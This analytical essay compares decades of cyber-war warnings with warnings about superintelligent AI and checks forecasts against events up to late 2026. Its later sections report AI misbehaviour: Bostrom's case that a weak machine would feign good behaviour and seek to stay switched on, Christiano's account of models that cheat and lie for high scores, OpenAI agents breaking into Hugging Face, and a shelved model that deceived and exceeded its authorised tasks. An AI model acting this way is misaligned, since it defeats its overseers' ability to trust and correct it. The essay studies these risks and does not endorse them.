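The best-known warning came from Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012). He began with Shamoon, a virus that had ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company two months earlier. He said that intruders had already got into the control systems of some American infrastructure, and that attackers could derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate city water or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. Several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that killed people and paralysed the nation, he said. Panetta gave no date but called it "a pre-9/11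 moment", which suggests that he expected an attack soon.

| Warning | Predicted event | Date | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartau, 1991 | A devastating attack on poorly protected computers | None | Many damaging intrusions, none comparable to Pearl Harbor |
| Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 1993 | Knowledge, not size or speed, decides wars | Future wars | Size still mattered greatly in Ukraine |
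| Clarke and Knake, 2010 | Over 100 American cities lose power within 15 minutes | Already possible | Has not happened |
| Panetta, 2012 | An attack kills Americans and paralyses the country | Soon, by implication | Has not happened |

Thirty-five years without a cyber Pearl Harbor are stronger evidence against some of these warnings than others. If the chance of one had been 10% in every year since 1991, the chance of getting through all 35 years without one would have been about 2.5% (0.9^35), so anybody who believed in a figure that high was very probably wrong. With a yearly chance of 5%, it would have been about 17%, and with 2%, about 49%. The record is therefore strong evidence against predictions that the attack was imminent, but hardly any evidence against predictions that it would happen about once in fifty years.

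In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton of the University of Utah traced the comparison between cyber attacks and Pearl Harbor from 1991 to 2016. They found that its meaning had hardly changed. Government officials did the most to spread it, and journalists repeated their claims uncritically. The claims often lacked evidence and didn't make clear who might attack. That made them harder to test, and harder to act on because a company defends itself differently against a criminal gang than against a foreign army.

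### Whether a cyberattack can be an act of war

Thomas Rid, then at King's College London, argued in a 2012 article that cyber war had never happened and was unlikely to. Following Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, Rid set three conditions for an act of war. It must be violent, meaning that it could kill someone. It must be instrumental, meaning that the attacker uses it to force an enemy to do something. And it must be political, meaning that it serves a larger purpose that one side eventually acknowledges or that others can attribute to that side. Rid went through the known cyberattacks and found none that met all three conditions.

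Of the conditions in Rid's definition of war, cyber attacks most often failed to meet the one requiring violence. A British air force officer's review of Rid's 2013 book, *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, quotes his observation that "not a single human being has been killed or hurt" by an attack carried out through code. That is no longer safe to say, because in 2025 a London hospital trust acknowledged that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing service had contributed to a patient's death. But the attackers were criminals who wanted money, so this was not an act of war by Rid's definition either.

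Rid thinks that states use computers for three other purposes, all much older than computers: espionage (stealing secrets), sabotage (weakening or disabling an economic or military system), and subversion (undermining trust in a government or other authority). He argues in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* that the focus on war distracts from these non-violent confrontations, which he considers the real challenge.

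In the SolarWinds operation of 2020, for example, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software and got into several American government departments. The operation did no physical damage, and neither the National Security Agency nor Microsoft noticed it at the time. The political scientist Brandon Valeriano wrote afterwards that the deeper challenge was how to defend against espionage, and that American operations inside foreign networks did little to help.

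John Stone, a colleague of Rid's at King's College, attacked the first condition in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2013). He argues that war requires force and violence, but that violence can consist of breaking things without killing people. In 1943 American bombers raided the German town of Schweinfurt twice to destroy its ball-bearing factories. The raids killed 479 people on the ground, but killing them was not the purpose. If war had to involve killing, Stone says, the raids would count as mere sabotage, which he considers absurd. He adds that pressing a few keys can be an act of force, since technology can turn a small force into a great deal of violence, as a thin dagger does.

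Stone's Schweinfurt example doesn't quite work. Rid requires only that an act of war be potentially lethal, and dropping bombs on a town obviously is. Stone needs an example of a raid that destroys a factory with no chance of hurting anybody, and it's less clear whether most people would call that war. Stone is more convincing on attribution. A state could secretly wreck another's power stations for a political purpose, and it would be strange to wait for someone to admit it before deciding whether it was war.

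Rid (2013), in *More Attacks, Less Violence*, answers that code can't hurt a human body directly. It has to take over a machine that already contains dangerous energy, such as a turbine or a train, which is difficult. Rid also argues that cyberattacks make conflict less violent overall, because a saboteur can now stop a production line without smashing it or even entering the building. This may be true of most attacks, but it doesn't show that the worst possible attack would be mild.

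Lawyers mostly avoid this argument by asking how much harm an attack does. Watcharaporn (2026) explains in *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* that, under an influential manual on international law, a cyber operation is a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a physical attack that qualifies as one. By that test, opening a dam's floodgates by computer could be equivalent to bombing it. Clarke and Knake's much wider definition includes any action by a state to penetrate another nation's computers to cause damage or disruption. By that standard, cyber war has already happened many times. Much of the dispute is therefore about what the term means. A water company deciding what to spend on security needs to know how likely an attack is and how bad it would be, whatever lawyers would call it.

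Watcharaporn also considers the objection that a naval blockade counts as an act of war even if there is no bloodshed. Watcharaporn replies that a blockade is open and continuous, and its victim knows how to end it. Hackers usually hide who they are, which makes it hard for them to demand anything.

Jason Healey, a cyber conflict scholar at Columbia University, has a different objection to the sceptics. He argues that societies are becoming more dependent on networks. An attacker in 1995 could do little to a hospital that kept its records on paper. When cars, pumps and medical devices are all controlled over a network, an attacker can break them and hurt people. If Healey is right, the yearly chance of disaster has been rising, and the 35 quiet years are a poor guide to the next 35. But defences have also improved. Greater dependence doesn't show whether they have kept up, and the attacks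 themselves are better evidence of that.

### What state attacks have done

These are the attacks that people cite most often, with the best-known estimates of their effects. Russia, or groups that Western governments link to it, carried out most of them. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made Stuxnet, and the American government says that Volt Typhoon works for China.

| Attack | Effect | Duration |
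|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2007 | Floods of traffic blocked bank, news and government websites | About three weeks, on and off |
| Stuxnet, Iran, found in 2010 | Ruined about 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Iran replaced them |
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | One to six hours |
| Ukrainian power grid, 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv lost power | About an hour |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion of damage worldwide | Weeks for some companies |
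| Viasat satellite network, 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems stopped working | Weeks for some users |
| Volt Typhoon, revealed in 2023 | Hidden access to American infrastructure, no known disruption | At least five years in some networks |
| Polish power grid, December 2025 | No blackout, but about 500,000 people could have lost power | None |

The attacks on Ukraine's grid came closest to the scenario in the warnings. In December 2015 Russian intruders took over the screens at three electricity distributors and opened the circuit breakers while the operators watched. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The attackers used more advanced software the next year, but the blackout was shorter. The security company Dragos later concluded that in the second attack they had also tried to cause lasting damage by disabling equipment that protects the grid from surges,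 so that the grid would be damaged when the operators restored power, but had failed because they made mistakes.

NotPetya is the strongest evidence against the view that sabotage by computer is a minor problem. Russian military hackers put it into Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world and erased their data. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million. A White House estimate put the total damage at $10 billion, a tenth of the damage in GovAI's imagined grid attack. Some of the damage was probably accidental, since the worm also hit companies in Russia. The warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor imagined an enemy who chose the targets carefully, but NotPetya, the costliest attack so far, spread beyond its makers' control.

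Stuxnet showed that code can destroy machinery in a heavily guarded building. It changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Watcharaporn says it delayed the country's nuclear programme for years, though other analysts think the delay was much shorter. Stuxnet didn't persuade Iran to give up enriching uranium.

Volt Typhoon differs from the earlier cases because it hasn't disrupted anything. In February 2024 American agencies said that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems, where there was little worth stealing. They concluded that it was preparing to disrupt those systems in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan. China denies involvement. If the agencies are right, Clarke and Panetta were correct that a foreign state would get into American infrastructure in advance. But a state that can shut off the power may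 never choose to, for the same reasons that it doesn't fire its missiles.

The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025, in winter weather, hit about 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplied heat and electricity. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating, and security software stopped the attackers from erasing the heating plant's computers. The Polish government blamed Russia. The figure of 500,000 people is an official estimate of how many might have been affected, so it is evidence of what attackers attempt, while the blackouts of 2015 and 2016 remain better evidence of what they can do.

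States have also used cyberattacks in the conflicts of 2026. In January American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, while much of Caracas was dark. President Trump said the lights were off because of "a certain expertise that we have", and the country's top general credited Cyber Command with helping to clear a path. American aircraft were also bombing the area that night, so it's hard to say how much of the blackout hackers caused. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, a group that researchers link to Iranian intelligence said it had wiped computers at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. Stryker confirmed that a cyberattack had disrupted its business. The July attacks on American water systems would be another example if a state was behind them.

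Caracas fits a pattern Watcharaporn describes, in which a cyberattack opens the way for soldiers or aircraft. In 2007 Israel reportedly fed false images to Syrian air-defence radars while its jets bombed a suspected reactor. The political scientist Erik Gartzke compares such attacks to an artillery barrage, which clears the enemy's trenches but still needs infantry to follow.

So far, Rid has been right that cyberattacks alone have not amounted to war, meaning a potentially lethal act that forces an enemy to give way. Clarke and Panetta have been right that states would attack power grids and prepare to attack more of them, but the effects have so far been smaller than they warned.

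### Why cyberattacks mattered less than expected in Ukraine

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many experts expected cyberattacks to play a large part. Keir Giles of Chatham House thought that a "destructive cyber onslaught" or missile strikes might serve Russia better than sending tanks across the border. Russia did send tanks, and its cyberattacks were much less effective than people had feared.

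CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* compares the war's first months with the two decades before. Between 2000 and 2020, Russia launched 28 recorded cyber campaigns against Ukraine. The researchers scored the severity of each from 0 to 10, where 10 means mass deaths. None scored above 5, which covers attempted physical destruction, and none made Ukraine change its policy. The researchers found 47 incidents between 29 November 2021 and 9 May 2022. Attacks had become more frequent but, on average, less severe.

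These figures have some weaknesses. The scale measures the type of damage better than its cost, since NotPetya must score 5 or less despite costing about $10 billion. The reports of wartime incidents come from the Ukrainian government and Microsoft, which were defending the networks and had reasons to describe the defence as a success. People also record small attacks more carefully during a war, which alone would lower the average severity. The count stops in May 2022, so it omits the December 2023 attack in which Russian hackers disabled Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and left about 24 million customers without service, some for days.

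Cyberattacks may have had a limited effect because they are a poor weapon in a full-scale war. They take months to prepare, they may fail when somebody updates the software, and engineers can often undo the damage. Missiles are more reliable, so CSIS expects commanders to prefer them once a war begins. In November 2022 President Zelensky said that Russian strikes had left more than 10 million people without power, far more than have lost it in any cyberattack on the grid.

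A second explanation is that Russia chose badly or held back. It expected to win within days, so it may not have wanted to wreck networks it hoped to take over. Levite (2023) points out in *Integrating Cyber Into Warfighting* that Russia's intelligence services ran its cyber operations and relied heavily on human agents. A country that had trained its hackers to work with its army might have done more damage.

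Ukraine's strong defence is the explanation that matters most for whether worry is useful. Levite argues that Russia's earlier attacks had alerted Ukraine and its allies, who improved their defences before the invasion. American military specialists arrived in December 2021 to look for intruders in Ukrainian networks. A week before the invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law so that government data could be stored on servers abroad, out of reach of hackers and missiles.

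Individual attacks help distinguish between these explanations. Even the successful ones mostly changed little, which fits the explanation that cyberattacks are a weak weapon. The attack on Viasat succeeded on the morning of the invasion, and a Ukrainian official called it a huge loss of communications, but Ukrainian forces held Kyiv. The loss of Kyivstar didn't visibly change the fighting either.

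Microsoft counted nearly 40 destructive cyber attacks in about the first six weeks of the war, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Russia was holding back. A wish to spare the power grid might explain why the grid survived the opening days, but it can't explain the period after October 2022, when Russia was bombing it.

The defences stopped at least one serious attack, as we would expect if they mattered. In April 2022 Ukrainian specialists and the security company ESET found and blocked software that could have opened circuit breakers at high-voltage substations. A Ukrainian official said it would have cut off power to about two million people. That estimate comes from the defending side, but it's better evidence than a general impression that the defence went well.

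The limits of cyberattacks are therefore the best explanation for why they didn't change the course of the war, though Ukraine's defences probably prevented some blackouts. The attacks of 2015 and 2016 also support this explanation, because the power came back within hours even though Ukraine's defences were much weaker then.

The next war may differ from the one in Ukraine. Levite warns that Russia's methods, the amount of outside help and the experience of Ukraine's defenders may all have been unusual. A six-hour blackout hardly matters in a war that lasts years, but in the first days of a war over Taiwan it could delay American ships and aircraft when hours mattered. That is presumably why a group such as Volt Typhoon would want access years in advance.

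Ukraine's preparation is good evidence for taking cyberattacks seriously, but only partial evidence for the value of imagining disasters that have never happened, because hackers had already caused two blackouts there, followed by the NotPetya attack. The arrival of American specialists in December 2021 is a clearer case of acting on a feared event, since the invasion was still only a forecast.

### Whether talk of war helped or harmed everyday security

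In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), Lawson and Middleton call the scenario a "dangerous distraction" that left the United States focused on the wrong threat in 2016, when Russia interfered in the presidential election by stealing and leaking emails rather than attacking power stations. They quote James Lewis of CSIS, who said the country had built a "cyber Maginot Line" by concentrating on infrastructure, a reference to the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

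The timing fits, but the claim also assumes that officials would have protected the emails if they had worried less about blackouts, which is doubtful. The Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, had told Congress months earlier that a "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat, so at least one very senior official already thought other threats mattered more. When the FBI first telephoned the Democratic National Committee about the intrusion, in 2015, the technician who took the call wasn't sure that the caller was really from the FBI. More talk of espionage might have helped, but a better procedure for handling warnings would have helped too.

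In *Hoaxers, Hackers, and Policymakers*, Meinel (2006) makes the more serious accusation that false warnings of an electronic Pearl Harbor led the FBI to move money and attention from terrorism to hackers in the late 1990s, and that this may have contributed to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The alleged shift is the kind of displacement one would expect if the distraction argument were right. The link to the attacks is much harder to support, because it depends on what the FBI would have discovered if it had kept those resources on terrorism.

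The war framing has also made it harder for companies to insure themselves. After NotPetya, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, and several refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. American courts sided with Merck, and the last insurers settled in 2024. By then Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to exclude the worst state-backed cyberattacks from ordinary cyber policies. The exclusion is reasonable, because insurers could go bankrupt if thousands of customers claimed at once. But a company with wrecked computers may now have to argue about which government was responsible before its insurer pays for repairs.

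Schneier (2013), reviewing Rid's book, feared that frightening talk of cyber war was being used to justify major changes to how the internet works. Watcharaporn is concerned that leaders who call a cyberattack war may respond too violently. Such responses have been rarer than one might expect, so warnings that the language of war would cause a war, like warnings of cyber war itself, have not been very accurate. Levite observes that even Russia's Western adversaries didn't treat its attacks on Ukraine's power supply as acts of war, and neither Iran nor Israel treated their long exchange of cyberattacks that way. Governments apparently want to keep the option of launching such attacks themselves.

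The case that the warnings helped rests mainly on the measures requested alongside them. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* suggests that some advocates of better security turn to doom scenarios because they are frustrated that nobody is listening. Panetta, for example, described derailed trains in his speech and then asked for minimum security standards at power plants, water works and gas pipelines, because too few companies had invested in "even basic cybersecurity". Such standards would also be useful against ordinary criminals, and experiments on frightening messages suggest that such messages should come with a remedy that works.

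Panetta's speech did not persuade Congress. The Senate had already blocked the bill he wanted in August 2012, and it blocked the bill again in November, a month after the speech. In 2013 President Obama issued an executive order that led to voluntary guidelines, which many companies now use. The warnings may have contributed to those guidelines.

Actual attacks had a quicker effect than warnings. In May 2021 a criminal gang's ransomware led Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, to shut down its pipeline for several days. The gang had got in with a stolen password for an old account that had no second identity check. Within weeks the government issued compulsory security rules for major pipelines. It had relied on voluntary ones for years, despite two decades of warnings about enemy states.

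The weaknesses in Poland four years later were just as ordinary. Investigators found devices at the wind and solar farms that still had their factory passwords, which the farms could have changed at almost no cost. They also found remote connections that required only a password to log in.

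## Warnings of superintelligent machines and what followed

Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so nobody can inspect it the way an inspector can check a wind farm for default passwords and get them changed. People have to judge the warnings about it by the predictions that can already be checked.

The warnings predict that machines will become very capable, that this will happen soon, and that such machines will be dangerous. Each prediction needs its own evidence, and a person can accept one and reject another. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that AI may already be about as general as human intelligence. But in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, a September 2026 interview, he rates extinction by AI about as likely as hostile aliens landing tomorrow.

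### From Good to Bostrom

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the first two predictions in 1965 and hinted at the third. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

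In 1965, I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, but none was. He was then more afraid of not having the machine than of having it. "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", his paper from that year, opens by saying that human survival depends on building one early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that "extinction" might be a better word than "survival" in that sentence.

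Other early predictions were no better. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge said that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range that still has a few years left.

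Before Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, researchers had estimated in several surveys when machines would match people at most jobs. Their combined median estimate was a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Bostrom thought these estimates gave too little probability to much later dates.

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* that such machines would be dangerous hardly depended on when they would arrive. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, and that machines with very different goals would mostly want the same means of reaching them, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. He added that a machine with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while it was weak. If that is right, good behaviour by weak machines is little evidence that stronger ones will be safe, and it is harder to say what evidence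 would count against the fear.

### What machines can do by late 2026

The prediction about ability has held up best. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproven since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

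Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a proof without running an experiment or asking a customer. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on more ordinary work, using freelance projects that professionals had already completed for pay. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. At first the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

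That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months. That rate can't continue, since the score can double only once more without passing 100%. Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so about half of the latest score comes from a single model's lead over the others. At 41.3%, the best agent still falls short on most projects, and a client who can't tell in advance which ones it will get wrong has to check them all.

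Machines have become very capable, but nobody has built a superintelligence. Mowshowitz, who expects AI to become extremely powerful, still finds it remarkably bad at writing.

### The dates

For most of the field's history, people who predicted when advances in AI would come expected them too early. Singal writes in *Will AI Kill You?* that AI had lagged behind some futurists' predictions for decades until eight Google researchers described a new kind of neural network in 2017. Since then, people have more often expected too little. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's systems possible, told CBS News in *We're racing towards huge dangers* that progress towards intelligent machines had gone "beyond our expectations".

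The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to overtake human AI researchers, though its members' median dates were somewhat later. On 10 November 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress a lot, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly all tasks before 2028.

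The group's biggest new piece of evidence came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on some tests as a year earlier, and that extra computing power didn't explain it. METR attributed the change to AI becoming better at helping Anthropic build AI, which is a small version of the process Good described. It may not lead to an intelligence explosion, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The forecast can be checked in thirteen months, when 2027 ends.

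### What the sceptics predicted

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people couldn't usefully work on crowding there because nobody had set foot on the planet. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later answered that the better comparison was planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

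Russell's reply is now more convincing than Ng's original argument, because companies are openly trying to build superintelligence. Ng is still sceptical but has given other reasons. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), Ng writes that exaggerated fears cause harm, partly because companies have used them to push governments to burden competitors, including those that publish their models openly. That objection doesn't depend on superintelligence being far away, so the progress of 2026 doesn't refute it.

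Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, made more specific claims. Brooks (2017) accepted that machines could in principle be as general as people, but thought researchers were "far, far further away" from knowing how to build such a machine than many pundits said. As evidence, he pointed out that no program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student a month into a first programming course. This was a good test because it was easy to check. By 2026, according to Singal, a large and growing share of programmers were supervising AI agents that wrote their code.

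Brooks also rejected the danger, arguing that nobody could ever build a program clever enough to subvert human society but unable to understand that it was causing people problems. This is a fair criticism of the paper-clip story if the story assumes the machine is confused about what people want. But a machine might understand what people want and not care, just as a con artist understands what the victim wants. Brooks also predicted that robots would not replace 95% of American groundskeepers within ten to twenty years, which can't be judged until at least 2027.

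Brooks compared imagined future machines to magic, and that warning remains useful whatever happens. When he expressed doubts about such machines, people told him he didn't understand how powerful they would be. That reply isn't an argument, and nobody could disprove it. Anybody who claims a superintelligence could do something should be able to say roughly how.

### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted both the ability and the danger of superintelligent machines. In 2023 he complained that people who fear extinction start with a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning, adding "one dubious assumption after another" (Marginal Revolution, *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). On 20 September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter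 to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates are a spectator sport, and suggested that any bet between them should be on predictions that could be checked.

In reply, Alexander went through Pinker's old predictions. In 2022 they had both joined an argument about whether larger language models would stop making mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two. Pinker doubted they would, but the next model could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that current models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". Pinker has since admitted underestimating language models and failing to foresee how recklessly companies would release them, according to a news summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家*.

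Their deeper disagreement is about intelligence. Pinker thinks it's a mistake to treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to machines. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "big" can mean tall, wide or heavy, and that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-2 in the same sense. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

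Alexander has the stronger argument about rising ability, since the same models did get better at most things at once. Pinker's remark about experiments still holds. However clever a machine is, it may have to wait weeks for cells to grow in a dish, and AI's fastest successes have come in mathematics, which requires no such waiting. The need to wait for experiments limits how quickly a superintelligence could gain power over the physical world, but it may not leave people enough time to react.

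The argument about danger is much less settled. Alexander has put the chance that AI exterminates humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls most extinction scenarios "preposterous". He points out that 2027 was only six weeks away when he published his long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November (Pinker, 2026). That is a little unfair to the scenario, in which machines overtake their makers in 2027 but don't kill everyone until mid-2030.

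Robbins (2026) picks out two more points in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire of the exchange. Pinker dismisses Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points", and thinks people have some protection because AI needs chips and electricity that humans supply. Alexander expects people to hand over control of such things voluntarily. Nothing that had happened by the end of 2026 could settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what people choose to do with machines they don't yet have.

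Robbins also notes that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Pinker is worried about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Much of this would also be worth having if Alexander were right about extinction. Two other sceptics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, take a similar approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society but see no reason to treat it as a separate species.

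### Scoring the forecasters

Old quotations are a poor way to compare two groups, because anybody can pick out a bad prediction by the other side. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided this problem by asking everyone the same questions in advance. In 2022 it gathered forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and the rest "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting competitions.

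By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to four results that AI achieved. Three were scores on the standard AI tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

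| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Someone who didn't expect language models to improve so quickly would get all four results wrong for that one reason, so they aren't four separate mistakes. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so general caution about technology doesn't explain why they underestimated AI.

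Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and as individuals neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend. That is partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. But the result suggests that clever arguments that a trend must soon stop deserve some suspicion.

The superforecasters were also far less worried about extinction. In the tournament's original report, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among the AI experts. The Institute found no meaningful link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, so the experts' accuracy about AI progress doesn't show that they are right about the danger.

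### Why the lack of a takeover is weak evidence

No AI has taken control from humanity. Sceptics can fairly say that the most important of the three predictions has not come true.

The main warnings concern machines that outdo people at almost everything. Until somebody builds one, people who fear such machines and people who don't will both expect to see no takeover, so the lack of one isn't evidence for either view. It does count against anyone who thought that much weaker machines would have seized power by now, but Good and Bostrom didn't say that.

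Some recent warnings are easier to test. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year, trouble with badly controlled AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of the collateral damage (quoted in Wennerberg 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). If you gave equal credence to Shlegeris and to a sceptic who put the chance at 0.1%, a quiet year should lower your credence in Shlegeris from 50% to about 44%, because he also thought a quiet year was the most likely outcome. It would take several such forecasts, each followed by a quiet year, to discredit him.

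Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks at earlier predictions that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming would destroy civilization, which is still here. It suggests that the modern West habitually expects technology to destroy it, but grants that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning. The record is a good reason to be suspicious of popular predictions of apocalypse, but it's less useful for estimating how likely one is. It's also biased, because nobody would be left to write about an apocalypse that had happened.

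If an uneventful decade proves so little, defenders of the fear should say what evidence would count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that these defenders don't, and that their story can't be tested. Barnett and his colleagues have a stake in the question, because they run a company that works on automating jobs, and critics say that work will help to destroy the world. One reader replied that it's unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence and ignore arguments. That is true, but people should still be uneasy about an argument that no observation could weaken.

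Researchers can already test some steps in the argument that superintelligent machines might take over. The argument would be much less plausible if training reliably gave machines the goals their makers intended. In lectures published as Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says that present methods produce models that pursue high scores and will increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Christiano thinks that if people built AI as fast as they could, the chance of a takeover would be about 50%. He also thinks the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July differed from a takeover attempt mainly because the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

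However, the Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) points out that newer models often do better than older ones on safety tests. If Christiano is right about cheating, this is less reassuring, because a model that has learned to please its examiners would also do well on the tests. Even so, his evidence supports only part of the argument. Cheating on a test shows that training can go wrong, but that is far from showing that AI could overthrow a government.

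### What early worry produced

The clearest product of early worry about superintelligence is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano took it up years before very capable systems existed. At OpenAI he helped invent a technique in which people compare a model's answers and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This technique helped make ChatGPT possible and made systems like it much better at following instructions. Christiano now runs a research centre looking for a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely. Bengio, who told CBS News that he should have seen the most serious risks earlier, leads another laboratory with similar aims.

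The warnings also led to outside evaluators such as METR, which began as part of Christiano's centre. After the July break-in, OpenAI let METR investigate, though Singal notes that the company severely limited what METR could look at. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

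People who worry about superintelligent machines have also had some influence on governments. MIT Technology Review's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* credits them with helping to shape the Biden administration's AI policy, much of which is no longer in force.

In autumn 2026 the companies began to delay releases. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. A company has ordinary commercial reasons to hold back such a product, but it first has to notice the problem, and the tests that revealed it grew out of years of research by people worried about deceptive machines. OpenAI released a successor in mid-November, so the public waited only a few weeks.

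On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next large model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. This is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals haven't stopped. The forecasters want a much bigger slowdown, which gives them some reason to find this one inadequate, but their estimate would have to be about ten times too low for the postponement to reach a month.

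The delay was meant to do more than gain time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal, that could help a lot even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. Across the wider industry, however, the Washington Post found little evidence in October that executives' calls for a slowdown had produced one, according to *We Did Warn You* (The Random Archivist, 2026).

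### Whether the warnings fed the race

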